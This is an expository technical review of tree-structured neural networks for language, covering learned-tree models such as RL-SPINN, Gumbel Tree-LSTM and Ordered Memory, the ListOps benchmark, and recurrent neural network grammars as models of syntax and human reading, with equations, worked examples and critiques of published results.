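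To find out what the sentence vectors encode, Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher trained small nonlinear probes on seven properties, including sentence length, the depth of the parse tree and the tense of the main clause. With RoBERTa's word vectors as input, the network's sentence vectors gave an average accuracy of 81.9%, compared with 75.9% for averages of the word vectors. But the network received the parse and the averages did not, so its higher accuracy on tree depth (48.8% against 42.9%) and on the main phrases of the sentence (87.1% against 75.0%) is expected. On an eighth property, which of 1,000 words the sentence contains, the network's vectors gave 40.9% and the averages 62.6%. They exclude this test from the average as an outlier.

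In ablations, dropping the task of reproducing a node's own text lowered average accuracy by about 9 to 10 points, depending on the source of the word vectors. Dropping all three syntactic tasks lowered accuracy by 0.8 points or less, and raised it slightly with word vectors from the language model Llama. The network still follows the parse in these runs, so they show that the extra syntactic training matters little, but they don't test whether the parse itself helps.

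In their most relevant test for interpretability, they added random noise to the syntactic vector of a phrase 10,000 times, left the children's semantic vectors unchanged, and measured how far the phrase's semantic vector moved. It moved further than phrases in their sample typically lie from the average phrase, so the syntactic vector strongly influences it. But the noise had a standard deviation of 1 in every entry, while the hidden-state part of the syntactic vector can only take values between −1 and 1, so many of the altered vectors were unlike any that a real phrase could produce. Swapping the syntactic vector of a noun phrase for that of a verb phrase would be a better test of whether the network responds to grammar. The experiments in the main text also include no balanced or right-branching trees, so eight years after Shi and colleagues' result it remains unclear how much this network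 benefits from the parse.

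## RL-SPINN and Gumbel Tree-LSTM: trees learned from a task

Shi and colleagues found that a Tree-LSTM performs about as well with balanced trees as with parses. Perhaps neither suits the task, and the network would do better with trees it learns itself. It would then have to learn both a parser and a composition function, supervised only by the answer to the task, such as whether a review is positive. Trying every tree is impractical because the number of possible binary trees grows from five for four words to more than 1.7 billion for twenty.

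### Parsing with a stack

SPINN (Stack-augmented Parser-Interpreter Neural Network), which Samuel Bowman and colleagues introduced in 2016, reduces tree-building to a series of two-way choices. It keeps a stack of vectors and a pointer to the next unread word. *Shift* puts the next word's vector on top of the stack. *Reduce* takes the top two vectors off, combines them with a Tree-LSTM and puts the result back. These seven steps build the textbook tree for *Write an essay quickly*:

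| Step | Operation | Stack afterwards | Unread words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | shift | Write | an essay quickly |
| 2 | shift | Write, an | essay quickly |
| 3 | shift | Write, an, essay | quickly |
| 4 | reduce | Write, (an essay) | quickly |
| 5 | reduce | (Write (an essay)) | quickly |
| 6 | shift | (Write (an essay)), quickly | none |
| 7 | reduce | ((Write (an essay)) quickly) | none |

Any tree over four words takes four shifts and three reduces, and their order determines the tree. Four shifts followed by three reduces give the right-branching tree. Reducing as soon as the stack holds two items gives the left-branching tree. Williams and colleagues point out that this last rule is very easy to learn, because the network only has to give *reduce* a high score at every step.

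The original SPINN learns from a parser's trees when to shift and when to reduce. RL-SPINN has the same architecture but is trained without those trees. A small network takes the top two stack vectors and the next word's vector and outputs a probability for each operation.

### Two ways to train a discrete choice

Neural networks normally learn from gradients, which measure how a tiny change in each weight would change the error. A tiny change in the parser's weights usually leaves the chosen operation the same, so the gradient is zero and the parser learns nothing.

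Yogatama, Blunsom and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Compose Words into Sentences with Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced the network later called RL-SPINN, get round this with trial and error. The network samples a series of operations, composes the sentence along the resulting tree and answers the question. The reward $R$ is the logarithm of the probability that it gave to the right answer. REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, then changes the parser's weights $\phi$ in the direction

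$$(R - b)\,\nabla_\phi \log p_\phi(t \mid x),$$

where $p_\phi(t \mid x)$ is the probability of sampling tree $t$ for sentence $x$, and $b$ is an optional baseline such as the average of recent rewards. Suppose one tree leads to a probability of 0.9 for the right answer and another leads to 0.6. Their rewards are −0.11 and −0.51. With a baseline of −0.31, the update makes the first tree more likely and the second less likely. This estimate is correct on average but very noisy, because a single number has to judge every operation in the tree. A sensible reduce in an otherwise bad tree becomes less likely along with the rest.

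Choi, Yoo and Lee (2017), in *Learning to Compose Task-Specific Tree Structures*, do without the stack. Their Gumbel Tree-LSTM composes every pair of neighbours, keeps one of the results, and repeats this until a single vector remains. If $\tilde{h}_i$ is the candidate vector for pair $i$, its score is

$$v_i = \frac{\exp(q \cdot \tilde{h}_i)}{\sum_j \exp(q \cdot \tilde{h}_j)},$$

where $q$ is a learned vector. In the first round, the example sentence has three candidates: *Write an*, *an essay* and *essay quickly*. If their dot products with $q$ were 0.5, 2.0 and 0.3, their scores would be 0.16, 0.71 and 0.13. After training, the network always merges the highest-scoring pair, here *an essay*, and then scores the two remaining candidates, *Write (an essay)* and *(an essay) quickly*.

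During training it samples a pair instead, by adding random "Gumbel" noise $g_i$ to each $\log v_i$ and taking the largest total. It also computes a soft version of the choice,

$$y_i = \frac{\exp((\log v_i + g_i)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp((\log v_j + g_j)/\tau)},$$

where the temperature $\tau$ controls how close the weights come to all-or-nothing. The straight-through method uses the hard choice to compute the answer and the soft weights to compute the gradients. The network passes on only the vector for *an essay*, but it learns as if it had passed on a blend of all three candidates, so every score receives a training signal. The drawback is bias, since the gradient belongs to a slightly different calculation from the one that produced the answer.

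### The original claims

Both groups reported better results than networks with parser trees. Yogatama and colleagues compared small networks that differed mainly in the order of composition:

| Task | Left to right | Parser's trees | Learned trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, accuracy | 84.7 | 85.3 | 86.5 |
| Inference, accuracy | 80.2 | 78.5 | 80.5 |
| Relatedness of two sentences, squared error | 0.394 | 0.381 | 0.359 |
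| Words of the next sentence, perplexity | 101.1 | 100.8 | 99.0 |

Scores on the last two tasks, where lower is better, improved further to 0.320 and 98.4 when the parser was rewarded for matching a conventional parse early in training and then left free to choose its own trees. Choi and colleagues reached 85.6% accuracy on the same inference data, compared with a published 83.2% for SPINN with vectors of the same size.

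RL-SPINN learned some sensible phrases, such as *a boy*, *his sleds* and *wearing sunglasses*, but it also grouped *outside a* and *playing frisbee in*. Choi and colleagues suggest that the best tree may differ from task to task. Given *i love this very much*, their network trained on inference grouped *i love this* first, while the one trained on sentiment started with *this very much*.

The overall scores were less encouraging. Yogatama and colleagues report an F1 of 41.7 against parser trees on the inference data, and give a figure of 41.4 for left-branching trees. If the second figure also measures agreement with the parser, the learned trees are hardly closer to syntax than trees that always branch left. Williams and colleagues instead read the 41.4 as the similarity between the learned trees and left-branching ones.

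### Training the networks again

Williams and colleagues rebuilt both networks in one codebase and trained each five times, with different random starts and settings, on just under a million inference pairs. They tested them mainly on MultiNLI, a dataset whose long and varied sentences they expected to encourage consistent trees. For comparison, they also trained a version of SPINN that imitates a parser and a plain version that composes in the same way as the Gumbel Tree-LSTM. In the table below, the accuracies come from each network's best run, and the other columns are averages.

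| Network | Accuracy | F1 with parser's trees | F1 with left-branching trees | F1 between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPINN | 66.9 | 70.2 | 19.3 | 71.5 |
| SPINN, plain version | 68.1 | 70.5 | 19.2 | 73.2 |
| RL-SPINN | 67.3 | 18.8 | 95.0 | 92.7 |
| Gumbel Tree-LSTM | 69.5 | 23.7 | 32.6 | 49.9 |
| Random trees | 68.0 | 27.0 | 27.9 | 32.6 |
| Balanced trees | 68.2 | 21.3 | 21.7 | 100 |
| LSTM, no tree | 69.1 | – | – | – |

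Only the Gumbel Tree-LSTM beat the networks that had learned to parse, and it was just 0.4 points ahead of an LSTM with no tree. Part of its lead came from a bidirectional GRU that read the sentence first and added context to each word's vector. Without the GRU, it scored 67.5 on MultiNLI, below the plain SPINN's 67.8, but it still led by 83.7 to 82.4 on an older and simpler dataset.

RL-SPINN produced nearly the same trees in every run, but only because it had collapsed to left-branching trees, which made it roughly equivalent to an ordinary recurrent network. Williams and colleagues could adjust its settings to get trees like those of Yogatama and colleagues, but the trees became trivial when they chose the settings for accuracy alone.

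The Gumbel Tree-LSTM's trees were less similar to the parser's than random trees were. Its trees were more consistent across runs than random trees would be, so it had learned some regular patterns, but most of them have little to do with grammar. It tended to build shallow trees, and it grouped the first two words into a phrase in 77% of sentences, compared with 28% for SPINN. That works for *the dog* but not for *Kings frequently*. Its most sensible pattern was joining a negation to the next word, which it did about 67% of the time, compared with 34% for random trees. Even this is wrong in *not at all*, where it groups *not at*.

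Another run of the same network would reach similar accuracy but combine the words in a quite different order, so the phrases formed in any one run explain little about why the network succeeds.

### A verb and its subject

Maillard, Clark and Yogatama (2017), in *Jointly Learning Sentence Embeddings and Syntax with Unsupervised Tree-LSTMs*, avoid the discrete choice by averaging the options. Their network computes a vector for every sequence of neighbouring words. For *an essay quickly*, it composes both *an* with *(essay quickly)* and *(an essay)* with *quickly*, then takes a weighted average of the two results. During training the weights become more extreme, until one option dominates and a person can read off a single tree.

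On natural language inference, the learned trees reached 81.6% accuracy, compared with 81.5% for supplied parses and 81.3% for right-branching trees. The gap was larger when the task was to find a word from its definition. For words absent from training, the right word had a median rank of 40 with learned trees, 51 with right-branching trees and 79 with supplied parses. However, the dataset's definitions had no punctuation, which probably made the parser's trees less accurate.

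Maillard and colleagues examined the trees for four sentences and noticed that the network joined verbs to their subjects first. In *Kim wrote essays*, this would mean grouping *Kim wrote*, while most textbooks group *wrote essays*. The network's grouping is defensible because combinatory categorial grammar, an established theory of syntax, allows it. But this grammar also allows the textbook grouping, so it is a lenient test, and four sentences are too few to show that the network follows it. Other choices, such as where the trees attached full stops and some determiners, did not match human intuition.

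### ListOps: a task that needs the right tree

These networks may have failed to find good trees because they couldn't, or because the tasks didn't require any. Nangia and Bowman (2018), in *ListOps*, separated the two explanations with a dataset of nested arithmetic, in which the right tree is known and makes the task easy. One expression is

```
[MAX 2 9 [MIN 4 7 ] 0 ]
```

The inner list gives the smaller of 4 and 7, which is 4. The outer list is then the largest of 2, 9, 4 and 0, so the answer is 9. The other operations are the median and the last digit of the sum. The reference tree works through each list from left to right and treats a finished inner list as one item:

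```
((((([MAX 2) 9) ((([MIN 4) 7) ])) 0) ])
```

Each vector along this tree only has to hold one operation and a partial result, such as "MAX, 9 so far". An LSTM that reads the symbols in order must keep track of every open list, and the lists are deeply nested. Ignoring the brackets doesn't work either. In `[MIN 5 [MAX 1 8 ] 6 ]`, the smallest number is 1, but the answer is 5.

Given the correct trees, a Tree-LSTM reached 98.7% accuracy. An LSTM reached 74.4% at best, RL-SPINN 64.8% and the Gumbel Tree-LSTM 61.0%. Trees from four runs of the same model agreed little more than random trees did, with an F1 of 30.8 for RL-SPINN and 32.3 for the Gumbel Tree-LSTM, compared with 30.1 for random trees. Both models remained far behind the LSTM when the number of training examples rose from 90,000 to 990,000. Nangia and Bowman suspect that the parser kept changing its strategy, so the composition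 function never had a stable tree to adapt to. Since the task clearly rewards the correct trees, the models' failure to find them was a failure to learn.

### What later networks changed

Havrylov, Kruszewski and Joulin (2019), in *Cooperative Learning of Disjoint Syntax and Semantics*, kept the Gumbel Tree-LSTM's way of merging neighbours and reached 99.2%. They gave the parser and the composition function separate weights, and trained the parser with an improved form of REINFORCE. The baseline is the network's result on the same expression when it always makes the merge the parser scores highest, so the parser isn't penalised just because an expression is hard. They also updated the parser several times per batch of examples, limiting the size of each update, which helps it learn as fast as the composition function.

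Accuracy fell to 64.7% when the parser and composition function shared weights, to 64.0% without the limited steps, and to 67.5% with an average-reward baseline. Havrylov and colleagues explain that the composition function usually learns faster than the parser and adapts to whatever trees it produces at first, so the parser gains little by producing others.

*Ordered Memory* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2019) replaced the hard choices of shift-reduce parsing with soft ones. Its network keeps unfinished phrases in an ordered stack of memory slots. For each new symbol, attention weights over the slots determine how many phrases to combine before adding the symbol, and running totals of those weights control which slots to overwrite. Because every step is continuous, the network can be trained with ordinary gradients. The slot with the largest weight at each symbol determines the tree. Ordered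 Memory solved ListOps with 99.97% accuracy and a tree F1 of 100, consistently over three runs. Its accuracy depended on a new composition function, the gated recursive cell, as well as the parsing mechanism. Replacing the cell with a plain composition function lowered accuracy to 63.1%.

Chowdhury and Caragea (2023), in *Beam Tree Recursive Cells*, returned to merging neighbours but made the search less greedy. The Gumbel Tree-LSTM makes one merge at a time and can't undo a mistake. A beam tree cell keeps the five partial trees with the highest total scores, then averages the five final vectors with weights based on those scores. In an improved version, the fifth place holds a weighted blend of all the partial trees outside the top four, so that they also receive a training signal. They trained their networks on expressions of up to 100 symbols and tested them on expressions of 900 to 1,000.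 A Gumbel network with the gated recursive cell scored 37.9%, Ordered Memory 76.9%, the beam tree cell 86.7% and its improved version 97.2%.

They also found that correct parsing does not ensure accuracy when operations have more arguments than in training. No operation in training had more than five arguments. When operations in the test expressions had ten, a network with the correct trees scored only 80.5%, and Ordered Memory scored 84.2%. The correct tree shows which numbers belong to which operation, but the composition function can still get the sum or the median wrong.

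A follow-up by Chowdhury and Caragea (2023), *Efficient Beam Tree Recursion*, cut memory use by a factor of 10 to 16 and further improved the ListOps results. Researchers still use ListOps. *Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units* (2026), for example, compares an LSTM, a Transformer and a new recurrent network on freshly generated ListOps expressions.

### Does a learned tree have to match a linguist's?

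A tree learned for a task does not always need to match a treebank. On Bowman and colleagues' artificial language of logic, Ordered Memory's F1 against the reference trees averaged 84.3 with a standard deviation of 14.4, yet its accuracy barely varied. Shen and colleagues inspected the differing trees and found that all were valid ways to compute the answer, much as 2 + 3 + 4 can be added starting from either end.

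On ordinary sentences, the network of Havrylov and colleagues tests the reply more fairly than RL-SPINN does, because its ListOps results show that it can find a tree when a task needs one. When they trained it on inference and sentiment, it had no strong preference for any grammar, and its trees were very similar to balanced ones. Two of four runs on MultiNLI collapsed to left-branching trees. They had chosen the settings for those runs for accuracy and left out some of the measures that help the parser explore, so a better tree may still exist, but the collapse suggests that these tasks offer little reward for finding one.

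Another way to test the reply is to check whether different runs learn consistent trees, which Arps and colleagues have since done for newer models. The Gumbel Tree-LSTM's trees are only weakly consistent, and much of the agreement may come from shallow trees with paired words at the edges. Learned trees can still have practical value. Beam tree cells scored 71.6% on MultiNLI, hardly better than the 71.2% of a recurrent network with the same cell, but when the test sentences were padded with tautologies, they scored 64.7% and the recurrent network 49.0%. This is evidence that beam tree cells compose sentences more robustly, but it doesn't show that their trees form a readable grammar.

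The training objective may matter more than the parser. DIORA, which Drozdov and colleagues introduced in 2019, also computes vectors for all stretches of a sentence, but it learns to reconstruct each word from its context instead of answering a question about the whole. *Hierarchical Token Merging with Recursive Autoencoders for Unsupervised Grammar Induction* (2026) reports an average F1 of 55.7 for DIORA on the *Wall Street Journal* corpus, varying by only about 0.5 between runs. Right-branching trees score 16.5 in that comparison but 39.8 in *Ordered Neurons*, so the scoring evidently differs and the 55.7 should not be compared with results from that paper. Even so, DIORA's trees are consistent and far from trivial. A likely reason is that predicting a word depends on which other words it belongs with, while a single label for a pair of sentences provides very little information about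 that.

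## Recurrent neural network grammars: generating the parse with the sentence

Like DIORA, recurrent neural network grammars (RNNGs) learn by predicting words, but they also predict the parse tree. Dyer, Kuncoro and colleagues introduced them in *Recurrent Neural Network Grammars* (2016). An RNNG builds the sentence and its tree together from left to right, whereas a Tree-LSTM needs both to be complete before it can start. The part of the tree that the RNNG has already built helps determine the next word. The original version learns from parses supplied by a treebank, but after training it produces its own trees.

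### Three actions and a stack

Like SPINN, an RNNG keeps a stack of vectors, but its stack also holds phrases that it has started and not yet finished. It has three actions:

- Open a phrase: put a label on the stack, such as NP (noun phrase) or VP (verb phrase).
- Generate a word: choose a word and put its vector on the stack.
- Close the phrase: take everything back to the last open label off the stack, combine it into one vector, and put that vector on the stack.

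Ten actions generate *Write an essay quickly* along with its textbook tree. In the table, a bracket without a partner marks an unfinished phrase.

| Step | Action | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | open VP | (VP |
| 2 | open VP | (VP, (VP |
| 3 | generate *Write* | (VP, (VP, Write |
| 4 | open NP | (VP, (VP, Write, (NP |
| 5 | generate *an* | (VP, (VP, Write, (NP, an |
| 6 | generate *essay* | (VP, (VP, Write, (NP, an, essay |
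| 7 | close | (VP, (VP, Write, (NP an essay) |
| 8 | close | (VP, (VP Write (NP an essay)) |
| 9 | generate *quickly* | (VP, (VP Write (NP an essay)), quickly |
| 10 | close | (VP (VP Write (NP an essay)) quickly) |

At step 7, a single vector for *an essay* replaces the label and the two words. A phrase can have any number of parts, so the composition function is a bidirectional LSTM. One LSTM reads NP, *an*, *essay* and another reads NP, *essay*, *an*. Both read the label first, so the type of phrase can affect how they process the words. A learned layer then turns their final states into the phrase's vector.

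To choose the next action, the network uses three more LSTMs, which summarise the stack ($s_t$), the words generated so far ($o_t$) and the history of actions ($h_t$). It combines the summaries and scores every action $a$ that the current stack permits:

$$u_t = \tanh(W[o_t; s_t; h_t] + c), \qquad p(a_t = a \mid a_{<t}) = \frac{\exp(r_a \cdot u_t + b_a)}{\sum_{a'} \exp(r_{a'} \cdot u_t + b_{a'})}.$$

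Here $r_a$ and $b_a$ are learned parameters for action $a$. The restrictions on actions only ensure that the brackets match and that no phrase is empty. Despite the name, an RNNG contains no list of grammar rules. It could generate a verb phrase consisting of *an quickly*, and only the learned weights make this improbable.

### From actions to the probability of a sentence

Each tree corresponds to exactly one series of actions, so the joint probability of a sentence $x$ and a tree $y$ is the product of the probabilities of the actions:

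$$p(x, y) = \prod_t p(a_t \mid a_{<t}).$$

Language modeling also requires the probability of the sentence alone. *I saw the man with the telescope* has two sensible trees and many absurd ones, and the network could have produced the sentence with any of them. The sentence's probability is therefore the sum over all its trees, $p(x) = \sum_y p(x, y)$. Classical context-free grammars allow a shortcut for this sum, because the probability of a phrase's contents doesn't depend on what surrounds it. An RNNG doesn't allow this shortcut, because every action depends on all the earlier ones.

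Dyer and colleagues instead estimate the sum by importance sampling. They train a second version of the network as an ordinary parser, which sees the whole sentence and gives each tree a probability $q(y \mid x)$. They then sample $N$ trees from this parser and compute

$$p(x) \approx \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{p(x, y^{(i)})}{q(y^{(i)} \mid x)}.$$

Suppose a sentence has only two trees, with joint probabilities of 0.006 and 0.002, and the parser proposes the first 80% of the time. Dividing each joint probability by its proposal probability $q$ gives 0.006/0.8 = 0.0075 and 0.002/0.2 = 0.01. Over many samples, these ratios average 0.8 × 0.0075 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.008, which is the sum of the two joint probabilities. Dividing by $q$ corrects for the parser proposing the first tree more often.

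On the Penn Treebank, the RNNG had a perplexity of 105.2, compared with 113.4 for an LSTM. On a Chinese treebank, the RNNG had 148.5 and the LSTM 207.3. To parse a sentence, Dyer and colleagues sampled 100 trees and kept the one with the highest joint probability. This method had an F1 of 93.3 in English.

These are corrected results. In the first implementation, a programming error accidentally ablated the last part of every phrase by replacing it with a second copy of the label, so the vector for *the hungry cat* included *the* and *hungry* but not *cat*. The faulty network still reached an F1 of 92.4. Its English perplexity, 102.4, was slightly better than the corrected network's, though its Chinese perplexity was much worse at 171.9. It could do without the missing words in the phrase vectors partly because it could also get them from $o_t$. A readable stack therefore doesn't guarantee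 that the network relies on the stack's contents.

### Which parts the network needs

Kuncoro, Ballesteros and colleagues (2016), in *What Do Recurrent Neural Network Grammars Learn About Syntax?*, tested this more systematically. The stack, the words and the action history overlap so much that a network without any one of them still has all the information about the partial tree. But only the stack contains composed phrase vectors. They trained a new network for each ablation:

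| Network | Parsing F1 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Full RNNG | 93.3 | 105.2 |
| No action history | 93.2 | 105.7 |
| No word summary | 93.3 | 106.1 |
| No stack | 92.5 | 113.1 |
| Stack only | 93.6 | 101.2 |
| LSTM, no tree | – | 113.4 |

Without the stack, the network predicted words about as badly as an LSTM trained without parses. The parsing score fell much less, by 0.8 points. The stack-only network did best on both measures. Kuncoro and colleagues attribute this to overfitting in the full network, whose extra summaries contain patterns that fit the training data but don't generalise.

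The stack-only network is also the easiest to explain because, as in a Tree-LSTM, the words in a finished phrase can affect later steps only through the phrase's vector. In the full network, they can also affect later steps through routes outside the tree.

### Does the network find the heads of phrases?

To look inside the composition function, Kuncoro and colleagues replaced the bidirectional LSTM with an attention mechanism. For a phrase with label $X$ and parts $c_1, \dots, c_k$, it computes

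$$a = \mathrm{softmax}\big([c_1 \cdots c_k]^{\top} V [u; o_X]\big), \qquad m = \sum_i a_i c_i,$$
$$g = \sigma(W_1 t_X + W_2 m + b), \qquad c = g \circ t_X + (1 - g) \circ m.$$

The vectors $o_X$ and $t_X$ are learned for each label, and $u$ is the network's current state. The weights $a_i$ determine how much each part contributes to the average $m$. The gate $g$ then mixes this average with the label's vector. The change did not reduce accuracy, with an F1 of 93.5 and a perplexity of 100.9.

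Many theories of syntax hold that one word, the head, determines how a phrase behaves. If the network had learned to identify heads, it should put most of the weight on a single part of each phrase, and it often did. In *the final hour*, the weights were 0.00, 0.18 and 0.81, which makes *hour* the head, as linguists would expect. In prepositional phrases, the preposition usually got the most weight. But in verb phrases, the object tended to get more weight than the verb. In one, *handle* got 0.09 and its object got 0.91, although the verb is the head under all the standard rules.

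Kuncoro and colleagues converted the attention weights into dependency trees by treating the part of each phrase with the largest weight as its head. The trees had an unlabeled attachment score (UAS) of 49.8 against one well-known set of head rules and 40.4 against another. With the first set, about 90% of verbs received the wrong head, compared with 30% of determiners. The paper's abstract describes the attention as "largely agreeing" with the rules, which overstates a match on at most half of the words. The weights also do not fully measure each part's influence, because the gate can replace much of the weighted average with the label's vector. Kuncoro and colleagues did not test whether altering the weights changed later predictions.

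They also trained a version on trees without labels. It identified phrases almost as accurately, with an unlabelled F1 of 93.5 compared with 94.2, and in a two-dimensional plot its phrase vectors formed clusters that largely matched the treebank categories it had not been given. The mismatches were often easy to explain. For example, prepositional phrases and subordinate clauses that began with the same word, such as *for*, ended up close together.

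### A direct test of composition

An RNNG might predict words well simply because its training includes parses. Kuncoro, Dyer and colleagues (2018), in *LSTMs Can Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies Well, But Modeling Structure Makes Them Better*, separated this possibility from the effect of composition. They tested networks on subject–verb agreement in sentences from Wikipedia. In *The flowers in the vase are blooming*, the verb must agree with *flowers*, not with the nearer noun *vase*. *Vase* is called an attractor because it comes between the subject and the verb and differs from the subject in number. A network passes if it gives *are* a higher probability than *is*.

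They compared three networks:

- an LSTM that reads only the words;
- an LSTM that also reads the tree, as a series of labels and brackets mixed in with the words;
- a stack-only RNNG.

Just before the verb, the LSTM with tree symbols has read fifteen symbols, while the RNNG's stack holds three items: an open sentence, a vector for *The flowers in the vase* and an open verb phrase.

On sentences with several attractors, the LSTM with tree symbols did about as well as the plain LSTM, and the RNNG did better than both. Over ten training runs, the average error rates of the plain LSTM and the RNNG were as follows:

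| Attractors | LSTM | RNNG |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.8% | 5.5% |
| 3 | 9.6% | 7.8% |
| 4 | 14.1% | 8.9% |

McCoy and colleagues' networks likewise gained little from brackets in the input until the architecture followed the tree.

The RNNG's trees came from a parser that had seen the whole sentence, so they might have revealed the answer. Kuncoro and colleagues therefore repeated the test on smaller samples, with trees that the RNNG built from only the preceding words. Its error rate fell further, from 9.4% to 7.1% with four attractors and from 12% to 8.2% with five.

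The RNNG's advantage is confined to hard sentences. About 95% of the test sentences have no attractor, and on those the RNNG was slightly worse than the LSTM. It also had a higher perplexity, 77.9 compared with 72.6. The dataset has a weakness too, because the subject is the first noun in about 80% of the sentences with several attractors, as Kuncoro and colleagues note in their conference slides. They broke this link in a control experiment and found that the LSTM had relied on it.

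Composition both summarises the subject in one vector and brings that vector close to the verb. The experiment shows that the combination helps, but not how much of the benefit comes from a good summary and how much from the shorter distance. Testing an RNNG with a crude composition function, such as a plain average, would help to separate the two effects.

The order in which the network builds the tree made a smaller difference. The standard RNNG opens a phrase before generating any of its words. A bottom-up version, which labels a phrase only when it is complete, had an error rate of 9.7% on sentences with four attractors, and an intermediate version had 9.9%. The standard version did better by a statistically significant margin, but only 561 test sentences have four attractors, so a gap of 0.8 points amounts to four or five sentences per run.

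### Long-distance and nested dependencies

Wilcox, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Supervision Improves Learning of Non-Local Grammatical Dependencies*, tested two kinds of link between distant words other than agreement. The first involves words such as *ever*, which normally need a negative expression earlier in the sentence, as in *No student has ever left*. The second links a word like *who* to a gap later in the sentence. In *I know who the count insulted yesterday*, the gap comes after *insulted*, where the object would normally be. With the same training data, the networks that learned from parses outperformed an LSTM on both, and the RNNG did best. It also learned many of the "island" constraints, which prevent a word like *who* from linking to a gap inside certain structures, such as relative clauses.

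In *The diamond that the thief stole glittered*, one expectation is nested inside another, because *the diamond* needs a verb but the verb for *the thief* has to come first. An RNNG's stack suits such sentences because it holds the unfinished main clause while the network builds the relative clause. But a network may be able to approximate a stack without having one. In *Hierarchical Representation in Neural Language Models*, Wilcox, Levy and Futrell (2019) compared such sentences with versions in which the verbs were swapped, as in *The diamond that the thief glittered stole*. Two LSTMs and a Transformer assigned lower probabilities to the swapped verbs, while a model that sees only the four preceding words showed no clear difference. The LSTMs and the Transformer thus paired the subjects and verbs in the right order. They were less successful with islands. After an island ended, their expectation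 of a gap returned only in part, and it was robust in only one of the models. The study shows that plain networks have a rough equivalent of a stack, but it didn't test an RNNG, so it doesn't show how much better a real stack works.

### Trivial trees and induced trees

On many tasks, Tree-LSTMs did about as well with trivial trees as with parses, but RNNGs do worse with trivial trees. In *Unsupervised Recurrent Neural Network Grammars*, Kim, Rush and colleagues (2019) trained a simplified RNNG on several kinds of trees, and also trained a version that induces its own trees. The simplified RNNG doesn't label phrases, and each phrase has exactly two parts. The last column compares each network's trees with the treebank.

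| Trees | English perplexity | Chinese perplexity | English F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parses | 88.7 | 193.1 | 68.1 |
| Induced | 90.6 | 195.7 | 40.7 |
| Right-branching | 93.3 | 203.5 | 34.8 |
| Left-branching | 100.9 | 223.6 | 10.3 |
| Random | 113.2 | 209.1 | 17.0 |
| Recurrent network, no tree | 93.2 | 201.3 | – |

Parses lowered perplexity by about 5% in both languages compared with right-branching trees. A right-branching RNNG composes nothing until it has generated the last word, so it is nearly the same as an ordinary recurrent network and has nearly the same perplexity. The left-branching network composes as often as possible and did worse, so extra composition doesn't help unless the phrases are reasonable.

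To induce trees, Kim and colleagues had to train the network without knowing which tree to reward. They added a parser that gives every stretch of words a score and turns the scores into probabilities $q(z \mid x)$ for complete binary trees $z$. The RNNG and the parser then learn together to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log \frac{p(x, z)}{q(z \mid x)}\right],$$

which is never larger than $\log p(x)$ and equals it when the parser's probabilities match the RNNG's own preferences among trees. In the earlier example with joint probabilities of 0.006 and 0.002, the match requires $q$ to be 0.75 and 0.25. If the parser instead gives both trees 0.5, the bound corresponds to a sentence probability of about 0.0069 rather than 0.008. Training improves the bound both by making the sentence more probable and by bringing the parser and the RNNG into agreement.

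The parser is deliberately limited to scoring each stretch of words separately, which pushes the far more flexible RNNG towards orderly trees. When Kim and colleagues tried a shift-reduce parser without this limit, it always produced left-branching trees, as Williams and colleagues saw in RL-SPINN.

The limited parser did not collapse completely, but its trees leaned heavily to the right. Their F1 was 68.3 against right-branching trees and only 40.7 against the treebank. They contained 77% of the treebank's verb phrases, which in English often run to the end of the sentence, but only 40% of its noun phrases. Trees from two runs with different random starts had an F1 of 92.3 against each other. Much of this agreement must come from the shared rightward bias, but not all of it. About 32% of the phrases in an induced tree are absent from the right-branching tree, but only about 8% are absent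 from the other run's tree, so the two runs share roughly three-quarters or more of the phrases that the right-branching tree lacks.

The induced trees may be similar largely because the network responds to punctuation. Kim and colleagues report that it seemed to rely heavily on punctuation to find phrases, and that without punctuation they could not get it to produce better trees than simple right-branching ones. The induced trees are consistent and useful for predicting words, but they are weak evidence that the network has learned English grammar.

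In a test with minimal pairs, the network with induced trees chose the grammatical sentence 64.6% of the time, compared with 62.5% for the recurrent network and 69.3% for the RNNG trained on parses. The parses helped most with a group of agreement tests, where that RNNG scored 89.4% and the recurrent network 63.5%. But on words like *ever*, the RNNG scored only 46.8%, below both chance and the recurrent network's 58.7%. This conflicts with Wilcox and colleagues' result. The test sentences may explain the conflict, as may Kim and colleagues' small training corpus and unlabelled trees, but it suggests that parses help less reliably with this kind of dependency than with agreement.

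### RNNGs as models of human reading

Because RNNGs build phrases from left to right, psycholinguists use them as models of how people understand sentences. Transformer Grammars apply the RNNG idea to Transformers, and *If Attention Serves as a Cognitive Model of Human Memory Retrieval* (Yoshida, Isono and colleagues, 2025) found that their attention predicted reading times better than an ordinary Transformer's. The paper also cites studies from 2018 and 2024 in which language models that build syntactic structure predicted brain activity better than models that don't. These correlations are evidence that phrase structure matters to readers, but they don't establish that a network's internal states resemble a reader's.

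With an RNNG, unlike an ordinary language model, a researcher can list the parses under consideration and remove some of them. Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026) used this ability in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* to study sentences such as *The girl fed the lamb remained calm*, in which most readers first take *fed* as the main verb. In such sentences, people take over 300 milliseconds longer to read *remained* and the next two words than when *who was* precedes *fed*. Language models also assign higher surprisal to the ambiguous version, but the increase is far too small to account for the delay. In ordinary sentences, each bit of surprisal corresponds to about 2 milliseconds of reading time, so GPT-2's 4 extra bits predict a delay of about 8 milliseconds.

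One possible explanation is that people keep only a few parses in mind, while language models in effect average over many. Timkey and colleagues trained 20 RNNGs and varied the number of parses they kept at each word from 1 to 1,000. The predicted delay was generally largest with 2 to 10 parses, because the model then tended to discard the correct parse before the reader would need it. The delay was smallest with a single parse, because that parse was usually poor for the unambiguous sentence as well. But the predicted delay was far too short at every setting. Keeping few parses also worsened the predictions for ordinary sentences, so no single limit fitted both kinds of sentence.

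Timkey and colleagues then sorted the 1,000 parses by hand and kept only those in which *fed* is the main verb. The surprisal effect was larger than when the correct parse was always included, so the parse does influence the model's prediction of the next word in the expected direction. But the predicted delay was still far too short. They conclude that the RNNG assigns too much probability to *remained* even under parses that make it ungrammatical, and that readers probably also go back and reanalyse the sentence.

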